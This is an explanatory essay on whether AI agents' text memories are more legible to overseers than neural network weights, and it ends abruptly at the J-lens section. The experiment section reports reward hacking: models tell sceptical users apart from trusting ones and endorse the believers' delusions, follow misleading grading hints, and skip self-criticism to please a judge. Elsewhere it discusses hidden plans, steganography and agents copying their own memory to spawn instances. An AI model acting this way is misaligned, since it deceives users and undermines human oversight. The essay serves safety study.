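# Are the notes and memories that AI agents write in plain language easier to understand than neural network weights?

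## What agents write down and keep

An AI agent is a language model plus a program that runs it in a loop and lets it use tools, take actions and store text. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork, and these jobs can run for hours or recur every month. Agents record much of what they learn on the job in ordinary language, as notes to themselves, summaries and logs. Optimists point out that a person can read these files, whereas nobody can read the billions of numbers inside a neural network. Without knowing what agents write down, when they write it and who can see it, it is hard even to ask whether reading the files amounts to understanding the agent.

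### Why an agent has to take notes

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It processes text in pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Its output depends on the input text and on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them.

A model's context window is the text it can take in at one time. Anthropic lists windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens for Claude Code, its coding agent, and the larger holds roughly 750,000 English words. Agents fill this space quickly. The program calls the model repeatedly, and each call has to supply everything the model is to know: the instructions, the user's requests, every file the agent has opened, and every result a tool has returned. In documentation reproduced in Tech Dev Notes' *Context Compaction* (2026),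 xAI warns customers that each follow-up call resends every earlier message and that they pay for all of it. The model can't use anything that no longer fits, or that belongs to an earlier session, unless the agent stored it and reads it back.

*When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the usual reason for not training a model on what it learned that day. A day's work is a tiny amount of data by the standards of training. Updating the weights on it tends to cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training damages what the model could do before, unless the updates are so small that the model learns little. The post instead proposes leaving the weights alone and having the agent write notes when it finishes a task. Short notes stay in the context window permanently, and longer documentation is kept on disk for the agent to open when needed. A newer model can then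 use the same files. The post reports no experiment and acknowledges that current models are not yet very good at writing or using such notes, but the basic arrangement it describes matches what the makers of agents document.

All the text that an agent keeps outside its context window and can read again makes up its memory store.

### The kinds of stored text

**Instruction files** hold standing instructions, mostly written by people. Claude Code's instruction file is called CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic suggests filling it with build commands, naming conventions and "always do X" rules. AGENTS.md is a similar file that several coding agents share. Agents can also draft these files, and Claude Code has a command that makes the agent study a project and write a first version.

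**Condensed notes** are the short lessons, summaries and reminders that an agent draws from its experience. Claude Code writes them by default in local sessions. They cover the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, decisions about ongoing work, and where to find outside information. Claude decides what is worth keeping and is supposed to skip whatever it could work out from the code. An index file, MEMORY.md, points to separate topic files. At the start of each conversation, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, and the agent opens a topic file only when it judges it needs one. A note can therefore stay stored for months without entering the context window.

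OpenAI's coding agent Codex gets its notes by a different route. As OpenAI's *Memories* explains, Codex produces them in the background from earlier conversations, once a user has turned the feature on. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Memories*, an independent account, describes the steps:

1. When a conversation has sat idle for six hours, a smaller model reads the log of it and writes a detailed summary and a compact recap.
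2. From time to time, another agent merges the accumulated summaries into a searchable MEMORY.md and a short summary file.
3. The program inserts the short file into future sessions.

Some of these details may have changed since, but OpenAI's own list of settings does include one for the model that extracts memories and another for the model that consolidates them. The model that writes a note therefore may not be the one that did the work. The name of one file in Vaughan's account, "raw_memory", is misleading because a model has already summarised its contents. With OpenAI's *Chronicle* add-on, Codex also makes notes from captures of the user's screen.

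**Scratch notes** serve a single task. They include to-do lists, half-finished calculations, and records of which files the agent has already checked. They can be elaborate. Paterson, in *Agent memory as a file format*, reports seeing agents embed small data tables in their memory pages and then query them with database software. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, serves some of the same purposes for as long as it stays in the context window. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes settings that clear old reasoning and tool results from the conversation to make room.

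**Compaction summaries** are short accounts that replace a long conversation when the context window fills up. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction* describes, the process starts by default at 150,000 tokens. In the default prompt, the model is told that it may soon lose access to the raw history and is asked to write down anything that would help it continue, such as the state of the work, the next steps and what it has learned. Developers can replace that prompt with their own, so what survives depends partly on what they thought to ask for. An older template in Anthropic's published code also covered open questions, the user's preferences and any promises made to the user. AWS's *Compaction*, a guide to using Claude on Amazon's cloud service, includes a sample usage report in which 180,000 tokens go in and 3,500 come out, about 2 per cent. Those figures illustrate the report's format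 and do not measure typical use, but they give a fair idea of the scale.

**Raw records** are full, unsummarised traces of what the agent saw, thought and did, though in practice some are more complete than others. In *Codex (OpenAI) Session Files Structure*, lin-guanguo finds that Codex's session logs contain user messages, the model's replies, tool calls and tool results. A raw record is the obvious source for checking a condensed note, but it may be unavailable. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period but not memory files, so a note can remain after the transcript that supports it is gone.

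Some memory systems also convert passages into vectors, lists of numbers calculated so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. A program can then search by meaning as well as by matching words. The claim that agent memory is readable applies only to stored text, since vectors are no more legible to a person than weights are. Many systems keep both, so the claim still applies to their text. In Paterson's format, for instance, the memory is a folder of plain pages of up to about 1,300 words each, and the vector index is a cache that the user can delete.

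### Writing, losing and rereading a note

Suppose that a small firm has an agent send out its monthly invoices. The firm, the agent and its memory file are invented.

At the start of the month the program opens a session with an empty context window. It loads its own instructions, then the firm's instruction file, which contains a numbered procedure for invoicing, and then the memory file. The agent drafts an invoice to a customer called Acme with payment due in 30 days. The bookkeeper objects that Acme gets 45. The agent corrects the invoice and, since the same thing will come up next month, adds a line to its memory file. Later an export from the accounting software fails. The agent tries smaller batches, finds that the export works up to 500 rows, and writes that down as well. After a few months the file looks like this:

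```
Acme: net 45, not 30
Export fails over 500 rows, split
Skip step 4 for the usual ones
Approval: see Tuesday
```

("Net 45" is trade shorthand for payment due within 45 days.)

The agent can lose its context in two ways, neither of which changes the model's weights. The first is compaction, which happens when a job is long enough to fill the context window. The model writes a summary, the program drops the earlier messages, and the agent continues from the summary. Navid (2025), in *Automatic Context Compaction*, demonstrates this on a customer-service agent, whose work is similar to invoicing. The bookkeeper's exact words, the error message and the failed attempts are no longer in the window unless the summary includes them, although the newer method described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview* can keep recent turns word for word. The second is the end of the session, when the agent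 loses the whole window.

When a new session starts next month, the program loads the memory file into the context window, including the line "Acme: net 45, not 30". The model drafts the invoice with 45-day payment terms. That line is the session's only record of the bookkeeper's objection, unless a transcript still exists and the agent looks for it.

A model can load a note and still not follow it. Anthropic describes both CLAUDE.md and Claude's own notes as context, not enforced configuration. To block an action outright, it recommends a separate mechanism that runs regardless of what the model decides. A stranger could make reasonable sense of the Acme and export lines from the file alone, but the lines about step 4 and Tuesday depend on information it doesn't contain.

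### Which of this text users can read

Users can mostly read the notes that coding agents keep on their computers. Claude Code's notes are plain text files that users can read, edit or delete, and the program stamps its memory files with the time of the last write. Codex also keeps its memories in a local folder. OpenAI says users can inspect these files when troubleshooting, but advises against hand-editing them as the main way to control what Codex remembers. However, Anthropic's *Explore the context window* notes that Claude Code's core instructions load before anything else and that the user never sees them.

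AI companies return compaction summaries in different forms. Anthropic returns the summary as ordinary text. A newer version of the feature, labelled September 2026, adds a cryptographic signature, and according to AWS the server rejects altered summaries. OpenAI returns an encrypted item, which it calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". xAI also compresses the conversation into a single opaque item.

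According to OpenAI documentation that a user quotes in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on the company's developer forum, the user's own messages are kept word for word, while the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning go into an encrypted item. A developer who saved the earlier messages still has them, apart from the reasoning, which was already encrypted. But the developer cannot see which parts the model carried forward, or in what words. OpenAI's current instructions call the item "the summary", which suggests that the encrypted text may be ordinary prose, but nobody outside the company can check. Since Anthropic performs much the same operation in the open, the encryption looks like OpenAI's choice rather than a technical requirement.

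Consumer chatbots' memories are even harder to inspect. ChatGPT can draw on details that a user asked it to save. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes a separate setting that lets it draw on past conversations too. ChatGPT can show the user a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI cautions that the summary may not include every detail or source that the memory feature can use. An option beside the summary, "Don't mention this again", makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but does not delete the original source.

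Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tried to measure the gap between what chatbots store about their users and what they display. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal attributes and deliberately unusual details, and fed those details in ordinary conversation to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They then deleted the chat history but left the persistent memory in place, and compared the memory each product displayed with its answers to direct questions beginning "do you remember my". ChatGPT displayed 39.8 per cent of the attributes and revealed about 71 per cent when questioned. Gemini and Copilot displayed none but revealed 30 and 35 per cent respectively. Claude displayed 25 per cent and revealed the same share. Across the five products, questioning revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the displayed memory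 did.

The study used free accounts and only two invented people. The researchers inferred what a product had stored from its answers, so they could not tell whether the hidden part was text, vectors or something else. When they deleted the persistent memory as well, ChatGPT still disclosed the right attribute in about 27 per cent of its answers to direct questions. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from remnants of deleted chats rather than a hidden memory store. In either case, a user could not read everything that the product might draw on.

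Asking a chatbot to list its memories is less reliable than reading the stored files. Yet Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic's feature for importing memories from a rival service works this way. The user pastes a prompt into the old chatbot that asks for every stored memory and then for confirmation that the list is complete. When Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT a simpler question, "What do you remember about me?", it returned 31 per cent of the attributes, fewer than its own memory display contained. Anthropic's prompt is much more thorough and may well do better, but the user's only evidence that the list is complete is the old chatbot's confirmation.

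## The argument that text memory can simply be read

The hope that people could oversee an AI agent by reading its memory dates from 2023, when programmers began running language models in loops with files for goals, plans and observations. It drew new attention in 2026, as safety researchers turned to continual learning, which is learning that continues after a model's release. An agent can learn this way by writing notes or by changing its weights, and those optimistic about overseeing agents through their memory favour notes.

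### Beliefs and plans written as sentences

In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that "language agents" would be much easier to keep safe than other kinds of AI. Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town whose residents Park and colleagues had built on a language model. The program records each resident's observations as sentences in a "memory stream". The model scores the memories for importance, picks out those relevant to the moment and draws general conclusions from them. It then writes a plan for the day, which also goes into the stream. One resident wakes up intending to run in a local election and spends the day canvassing, and by evening the whole town is discussing his chances. Anyone could find out what he was planning by reading his memory stream.

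Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that nobody can read the network that produces these sentences, and they compare it to a brain. We can't explain a colleague's behaviour neuron by neuron, but we can explain it quite well by citing what she believes and wants. On their view, a language agent has beliefs, desires and plans in the same sense, and the program forces the agent to act on them, so an overseer can understand the agent through these without interpreting the network.

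Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also considered whether the underlying model might develop goals of its own and pursue them through the agent. They argued that because running an agent doesn't change the weights, the model could carry out a long-term plan only by storing information about it in the agent's memory, and "information stored in this way would not be secret". This argument has at least one gap, because a model whose training has already inclined it towards some goal could work out the same plan afresh in every session without writing it down. They added that the model has no incentive to mislead, since nobody tells it that its outputs drive an agent. That no longer describes current products. Anthropic's default compaction prompt, for example, makes clear that the model's summary is for its own later use.

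They put numbers on the benefit. An earlier analysis by Carlsmith had estimated the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AI as smart as people, given that someone builds it, by multiplying four probabilities:

| Step | Carlsmith | Large effect | Modest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
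| The power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

In the last two columns, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate how language agents might change the estimate. Readable memory lowers the figure in the third row, because an overseer can spot a plan written in English and shut the agent down. If that row went back to 0.4, the "large effect" total would rise from 0.05 to about 0.5 per cent. So in this model a tenfold reduction in risk depends on the assumption that overseers can catch such plans by reading the agent's memory. The inputs are judgements rather than measurements, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer them only for concreteness.

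The argument also extends beyond the memory file to an agent's intermediate reasoning and goals. An agent that prompts itself leaves both in a text transcript. A developer can add a goal such as avoiding harm and watch how the agent weighs it against the task. Advocates of this broader version concede that there will quickly be more transcripts than people can read, so they expect to need software that picks out the dangerous parts. They also worry about steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text.

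By 2026 the choice between text and weights had become practical. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a sequence of LessWrong posts by Rohan Subramani and co-authors, considers how agents that keep learning might go wrong. In the third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, they argue that most of the dangers are far worse when the learning is "unbounded and inscrutable". Unbounded learning can take an agent arbitrarily far from the version its makers tested, and inscrutable learning leaves nothing a person can check. For example, if an agent reflected on its goals and revised them, a person might see the revision in a text memory but would not see it in a weight change.

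How much of this benefit a developer gets depends on four features of the memory:

- **Storage.** The agent may keep memories as sentences or as vectors.
- **Retrieval.** A person may be able to follow how the agent found a memory, or the agent may search a space of vectors that nobody can interpret.
- **Modularity.** The memories may sit in files that someone can detach from the model, or be fused with it.
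- **Usage.** The agent may reason in words about each memory that it retrieves, or a memory may alter its output without any mention in the chain of thought.

The note files of today's coding agents are near the readable end on storage and modularity. Usage is harder to judge, because someone can read a file and still not see how it influences the agent.

Safety researchers broadly agree that it is better for a model's chain of thought to be in words than in strings of numbers, and many want to keep it that way for as long as possible. On this view, text memory deserves the same protection but has had less attention. It may not last, since a company could switch to vectors or weight changes as soon as they worked better.

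### Learning by rewriting a prompt

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, tested part of this argument by experiment. They compared two ways of raising a model's score on a task. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Prompt optimisation leaves the weights alone and improves the standing instructions that the model receives. They used an optimiser called GEPA, which works roughly like this:

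1. Start with some initial instructions for the model that will do the task.
2. Run that model on many training examples and score each response.
3. Show the examples, responses and scores to a second model, the optimiser, which proposes better instructions.
4. Repeat, keeping the instructions that score best.

Any strategy found this way has to go into the instructions, since nothing else changes. Biddulph and Carroll call such methods "legible learning".

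Three tasks with faulty scoring tested whether bad strategies would show up in the text. A model could earn points by exploiting the faults, which researchers call reward hacking. In the first task, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned points for following it. In the second, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. Records of past conversations marked some users as trusting and others as sceptical, and the model earned points for agreeing with the trusting ones. In the third, the model built chains of linked words and then criticised its own work. Another model graded the result after reading the criticism, so the first model could score higher by admitting no faults.

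The optimised instructions were often surprisingly explicit. One set for the second task contained a complete procedure: look through the user's history, classify the user as "The Skeptic" or "The Believer", then debunk the sceptic's suspicions and confirm the believer's with talk of quantum effects and security reports. Models that learned the same trick through RL very rarely mentioned in their chains of thought that they were treating users differently according to trust.

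The pattern held in all three tasks. Instructions that produced frequent hacking described the hack in a significant majority of cases, while models trained by RL to hack at similar rates described it less consistently in their reasoning. The researchers had picked tasks in which a model can hack without thinking it through, which puts chain of thought at a disadvantage. They also compared instructions with chains of thought, and did not try to read the strategy from the trained weights. Still, the result supports the optimists, because it shows that when an agent can learn only by writing English, it states at least some of its bad lessons plainly.

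Because the memory was text, Biddulph and Carroll could also repair it by having another model delete only the passages that described hacking. In general, the model then hacked less, scored lower on the faulty measure, and performed better on the intended task. After RL, a single strategy can't be removed from the weights by deleting a sentence.

Three of Biddulph and Carroll's findings limit how far the result supports the argument. The first is that the deletion sometimes removed the main description of a hack but left other phrases that still encouraged it. In these cases, hacking fell but did not stop. In the multiple-choice task, where some hints took the form of a fake script for grading answers, the sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the script's answer more often. In the task with trusting users, advice to use jargon such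 as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model endorse the users' delusions. A careful reader might well have found these phrases odd, as Biddulph and Carroll suggest, but would have had to guess at their effect.

Hacks that the model already practised were a more serious problem. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any optimisation had taken place, so the optimised instructions did not need to mention it. An overseer who reads only what an agent has learned will miss habits the agent already had. The researchers got round the problem by demanding the self-criticism more forcefully in the task itself.

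Finally, in two of the three tasks, no set of readable instructions matched the reward that RL achieved. Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by showing the optimiser examples of work by an RL-trained "teacher" model, which helped even without the teacher's chain of thought. They suspect that some strategies are hard to put into words, though they also see much room for improvement. On these results, a company that cares mainly about performance would often have a reason to train the weights.

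Not every optimiser writes clear instructions. *PREFPO* (2026), which introduces a rival optimiser of the same name, reports that TextGrad lengthened its instructions by up to 14.7 times, against 4.7 times for PREFPO. A third of the text produced by another method, MIPROv2, was repetition. A model acting as judge flagged 85.8 per cent of TextGrad's prompts, and 37.2 per cent of PREFPO's, for gaming the evaluation. The paper compares its own method with competitors, but the differences are large enough to make it unsafe to generalise from GEPA's plainly stated instructions to all machine-written ones. Some optimisers that work directly on tokens can even produce random-looking strings that steer a model but mean nothing to a person.

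### Correcting and moving what an agent has learned

Because an agent's memory is kept in ordinary files, a programmer who finds a bad line can correct or delete it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that people can also keep successive versions of a stored prompt, compare them and go back to an earlier one. But mistakes persist too, so a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, rather than the single answer that a misleading explanation in one conversation may spoil.

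When an agent stores its lessons as text, developers can also filter those lessons, not just the material the agent sees. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains that someone with bad intentions might feed an agent harmful material in pieces that are each innocent on their own. A filter on the incoming material could miss the pattern, but a second filter can examine the lessons the agent stored.

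Text can remain useful after the model that wrote it is replaced. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, another copy of the essay *When Memories Get Good*, describes a hypothetical model with a context window of a million tokens. Each task uses about 500,000 tokens and produces about 1,000 tokens of new notes. At ten tasks a day, the notes take 50 days to fill the half of the window that the tasks leave free. By then the company has released a better model, which takes over the notes, compresses them and continues the work. Vectors or weight changes made for the old model might be useless to the new one.

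Companies have their own reasons to favor text memory. It makes faults easier to trace, and engineers don't have to build a new kind of memory around an ordinary language model. A model may also revise its memories most easily in the language it was trained on. Once programmers have written tools that rely on text, a weight-based memory has to be good enough to justify replacing them.

Text memory also has an advantage for testing. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains, an agent that learns by changing its weights has different weights after six months from those its makers evaluated, while an agent that looks things up in text keeps the same weights. This advantage is weaker than it may seem, because the tested model plus six months of notes can behave quite differently from the tested model alone,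 and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* acknowledges that evaluators will struggle to simulate months of accumulated memory before release. But developers can still remove the notes and get the tested system back.

Portability is also a risk. If everything an agent has learned sits in small files, the agent can copy them and start another instance of itself without stealing the model's weights. The sequence describes this as one way text memory may be riskier than weight changes, but it treats opaque memories shared among many agents as a greater concern.

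### The argument in steps

In its shortest form, the optimistic argument is that an agent's memories are in English and so we can check them by reading. Written out in full, it needs several more steps:

1. The agent keeps what it learns on the job as text, and its weights stay fixed.
2. The text is ordinary language that a person can open and read.
3. Someone reads, or reliably finds, the parts of the store that matter.
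4. That reader takes from each note what the agent takes from it.
5. The agent would behave differently if the notes were different.
6. What drives the agent's behaviour is present in the notes.
7. The notes come from the author and the time that they appear to come from, and nobody has altered them since.
8. So reading the store gives assurance.

Assurance here means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will not behave in a specified bad way. For the invoicing agent, the bad behaviour might be sending a bill that nobody has approved. The bookkeeper reads the memory file, finds no sign of this and lets the agent carry on. Whether she is right to do so depends on six conditions, stated in premises 2 to 7. Any one of them can fail while the others hold.

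**Readability** means that the memory is stored in ordinary language that a person can read. A diary written in a language its reader doesn't know may lack only this property. The writer may have been candid and thorough, and may have followed her own resolutions exactly, but her executor can't understand the diary without a translator.

**Coverage** requires that someone reads, or reliably finds, the parts of the store that matter. For example, a warehouse might hold several thousand boxes of letters, all genuine, frank and in plain English, with one letter recording an agreement to fix prices. If inspectors sample a few dozen boxes and nobody opens the one with that letter, they will miss the agreement and be satisfied with what they read.

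Understanding an agent's note requires **shared meaning**, which means that an outside reader takes from the note what the agent takes from it. When a regular at a café orders "the usual", the barista knows to make a flat white with oat milk, but a stranger at the next table can understand every word without knowing what was ordered. This failure is easier to overlook than a foreign language because the reader may not notice that there is anything to ask about. The invoicing agent's reminder to skip step 4 "for the usual ones" has the same defect, and there money is at stake.

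**Causal dependence** means that the agent would behave differently if the stored text were different. Suppose a commuter writes an accurate and complete plan for her drive to work, including her reason for avoiding the toll bridge, but then leaves it in a drawer and drives from habit. If a friend changed the route on the page, she would still drive the same way. The page describes her behaviour without controlling it, so it may go out of date without anyone noticing.

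In the next example, the figures in a building firm's accounts are correct, the auditor understands them, and the directors rely on them to set budgets, but the accounts omit the bribe that won the firm its largest contract. They fail on **completeness**, which requires that the stored text contain what drives behaviour. No agent's notes could literally meet this condition, because the weights contribute to everything the agent does, including its grammar. For assurance, it is enough that the notes contain whatever bears on the bad behaviour in question. The hack in the word-chain task showed that even this is demanding.

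Finally, suppose a clerk slips a forged page into a ledger, listing monthly payments to a supplier that doesn't exist. The cashier follows the ledger and sends the money. The page is legible, the auditor reads it and understands it as the cashier does, and it fully explains the payments. It lacks only **authenticity**, which requires that a text was written when, and by whom, it appears to have been. The auditor therefore wrongly concludes that the owner approved the supplier.

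Researchers use "faithful" both for text that a model acts on and for text that leaves out nothing important. The commuter's plan and the builder's accounts show why the difference matters. Someone who tested only whether the directors relied on the accounts would call them faithful and miss the bribe.

The optimists take these conditions into account. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on the agent's program to ensure causal dependence, and their claim about secret plans is a claim about completeness. Biddulph and Carroll measured something close to completeness for one kind of text, in a setup where learning could be stored only in that text. Their method also makes coverage easy, because each run ends in a single set of instructions that one person can study, whereas an agent's memory store keeps growing.

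### Whether learning will stay in text

The first premise is a prediction about technology. If agents come to learn mainly by changing their weights, their notes may remain readable but matter little.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, expects open-ended learning to require weight changes. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then putting textbooks on the subject in its context window. He predicts that the model would fail to answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

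His reason is that a language model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed series of layers. Information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps of understanding can build on one another. Linear algebra needs many such steps, because a reader who hasn't understood matrix multiplication can't understand eigenvectors. The model can write notes as it goes, but Byrnes regards these as extra pages of the textbook. To produce the next token, the model has to interpret the longer book in a single pass, using the same weights. A human student's brain changes as she studies, so her notes wouldn't help her much if she could send them back to herself at the start of the course.

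A commenter named Alex disagrees, arguing that when the model writes a token, the output of its last layer becomes an input to its first, so a chain of notes can support reasoning far deeper than one pass allows. A well-chosen explanation might let the model understand in its early layers what took many steps to work out. RL could teach a model to write such explanations, notice when one isn't working and look for another. Alex concedes that models at the time would fail Byrnes's test and that RL is an inefficient way to teach the skill. Byrnes answers that no text could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a model that had never encountered the subject.

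Nobody had run the experiment when they wrote, so the dispute rests on competing intuitions about what a pass can do. But in his reply, Alex suggests that a model might learn to construct analogies "tailored to the AI itself", which would weaken the optimists' case. The learning would stay in text, but the text would be written to suit the model. The better such notes worked, the less reason there would be to expect an outside reader to take the same meaning from them.

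Byrnes's objection also doesn't apply to everything an agent remembers. An agent needs no new concept to remember that Acme pays in 45 days. Alex argues that even automating AI research may require few ideas as deep as linear algebra, since so many existing ideas remain unexploited. *When Memories Get Good* goes further, arguing that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. If they are right, a large share of ordinary work could keep relying on text memory, even if the most original work did not.

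Learning could also move out of text because the full record of an agent's experience is too long. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens can hold only about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. Ten million would hold around six hours, and eight months would take ten billion. If text and audio were enough to capture the experience, about 40 million tokens might cover several months. Agents with today's context windows therefore have to condense what they record. In the invented case above, a task of 500,000 tokens leaves 1,000 tokens of notes, a reduction of 500 to 1. Whether those notes are enough depends on how much of a job's know-how a summary can preserve.

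Weight-based alternatives to text memory are under development. Samuel Knoche, in *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, describes designs that in effect keep training the model on the text it processes. He also thinks RL could eventually produce continual learning if high rewards required it, but he calls RL expensive and notes a shortage of open-ended training tasks with scoring that models can't exploit. Another commenter on Byrnes's post points to work that the company Sakana published in February 2026. Sakana trained one network to turn a document almost instantly into a small set of weight changes for another network. Byrnes does not count this as the open-ended learning he means, but a company could still use it to replace a folder of notes with a file of weight changes.

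Another objection concerns how agents are trained. Early agents worked through steps that their programmers had laid out, which made their behaviour easy to follow. Companies may get better results by training the whole agent on complicated tasks and rewarding it for the outcome. Such training does not reward intermediate steps that people can understand, so critics expect the planning to move inside the network and the written plan to become a formality.

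Defenders of text memory reply that language models reason well in words because they learned from people who did. They expect models to gain more and more from thinking step by step and using tools made for people, and they expect training on outcomes to mostly strengthen those habits. The makers of coding agents have so far kept text notes, which is consistent with this view. This evidence is inconclusive, because training could leave the notes in place while reducing their effect on what the agent does. Readability also depends on more than what works best. OpenAI and xAI, for example, already return compacted conversations in a form that their customers can't read.

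Some memories may be more efficient to keep as text and others as weight changes, so a developer could use both, and can also convert one into the other. A reader of Biddulph and Carroll's post suggests training the model to behave as though it had been given their cleaned-up instructions, so that it doesn't have to process them every time. The text would remain on file as a readable record of what the developer meant the model to learn, but editing it would not change the model until someone trained it again.

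## How far neural network weights can be read

The weights of a model large enough to run an agent are almost unreadable, as optimists about text memory tend to assume. But a person can read a very small network exactly, and researchers can recover parts of what a large model computes while it runs. In November 2026, several groups tested whether language models can read weights directly, with mixed results.

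### A network small enough to read

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. (Most neurons also add a constant, which is zero in this example.)

Take a network with one input, x, and two neurons. The first neuron multiplies x by 1 and the second multiplies it by −1. The output adds the two results, each with a weight of 1. Someone who knew the wiring and saw only the four weights, 1, −1, 1 and 1, could write down what the network does:

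```
output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
```

| x | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The network computes |x|, the size of x without its sign. When x is zero or positive, the first neuron gives x and the second gives zero. When x is negative, the first gives zero and the second gives −x. These cases cover every input, so the reader knows what the network will do even with numbers nobody has tried. She can also predict the effect of an edit. For example, changing the weight −1 to −2 would double the output for negative inputs. An agent's notes about itself never let her predict its behavior this fully.

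### Why this fails on a large model

The obvious obstacle to reading a model's weights is how many there are. A person reading one per second without sleeping would need more than 850 years to get through a model with 27 billion weights. A computer can do the arithmetic that uses them quickly, since running the model involves nothing else. The harder problem is working out what the numbers computed between the input and output represent.

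Each neuron in the network above has a single function, but this is rare in large models. As t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* explains, training spreads even simple concepts over many neurons, and a single neuron can help to represent several concepts. Researchers call this sharing of neurons superposition, and it lets a model represent more concepts than it has neurons.

A small example shows how that is possible. Suppose that a network has only two internal values in which to record whether a text is about invoices, weather or football. It could give each subject its own pair of numbers:

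| Subject | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 1 | 0 |
| Weather | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a subject, the next layer multiplies the values it receives by that subject's pair and adds the results. If the text is about invoices, the invoice test gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The other two tests give −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. So two values can represent three subjects if only one comes up at a time. If weather and football come up together, their pairs add up to (−1, 0), and each of their tests gives only 0.5. The first value rises for invoices and falls for both weather and football, so an inspector who watched it alone couldn't label it with a single subject.

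Networks also have no standard layout. In the absolute-value network, doubling the first neuron's input weight and halving its output weight doesn't change the output, because ReLU(2x) ÷ 2 equals ReLU(x). Neither does swapping the two neurons. A layer of 32 neurons can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders without changing the function the network computes. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models read and edit weights, scrambles the layout of its test networks in ways that preserve what they do, so that a model can't score well by remembering where things were. The lack of a standard layout also means that learning what neuron 17 does in one model doesn't help a person understand neuron 17 in another, whereas English words keep roughly the same meaning from one file to the next.

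OpenAI has tried building a more readable network by removing most of the connections between neurons. Leo Gao, a researcher there, told reporters that the network was at best as capable as GPT-1, a model from 2018, though nobody had compared the two directly. A company would have to give up a great deal of performance to get weights this readable.

### What researchers can extract from a running model

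Much interpretability research studies activations, the numbers that a network's neurons produce for a particular input. In the small network above, the weights are always 1, −1, 1 and 1, but the activations are 3 and 0 when x is 3, and 0 and 2 when x is −2. Ahmed (2026) points out in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that the main methods need someone to run the model or look at its internal states. They therefore provide evidence about the inputs that someone thought to try.

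A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. Researchers build and use one roughly as follows:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
2. They train a second, smaller network to rewrite each set of activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Each place in the list is a "feature".
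3. They look up the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.
4. They strengthen or suppress the feature and check whether the model's output changes as the name would suggest.

In the example with three subjects, a successful autoencoder would turn the two shared values back into separate features for invoices, weather and football. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) note in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that sparse autoencoders find millions of features in real models, far more than anyone can inspect. The features' names are also interpretations by a person or a model. Researchers have used GPT-4, for example, to write descriptions of individual neurons.

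Attribution graphs show how features combine to produce an answer. To build one for a prompt, researchers estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, then discard the weak links. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the graph might run from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". It would approximately explain that answer, but another prompt would need its own graph.

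Other researchers train language models to describe activations or weight changes. According to Ahmed's summary, Activation Oracles answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations. Natural-language autoencoders learn to explain activations in words without examples of correct explanations. Diff Interpretation Tuning trains an add-on that describes how further training changed a model's weights, which would suit an agent that learned by changing its weights. All of these give an overseer sentences to read, but the sentences are a second model's account of the first. She would have to check that account as she would an agent's notes, including for important omissions.

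### Reading the words a model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took up that question for a tool of their own. Their study, which Anthropic published in July, introduced the "Jacobian lens", or J-lens. It converts an activation into a ranked list of words:

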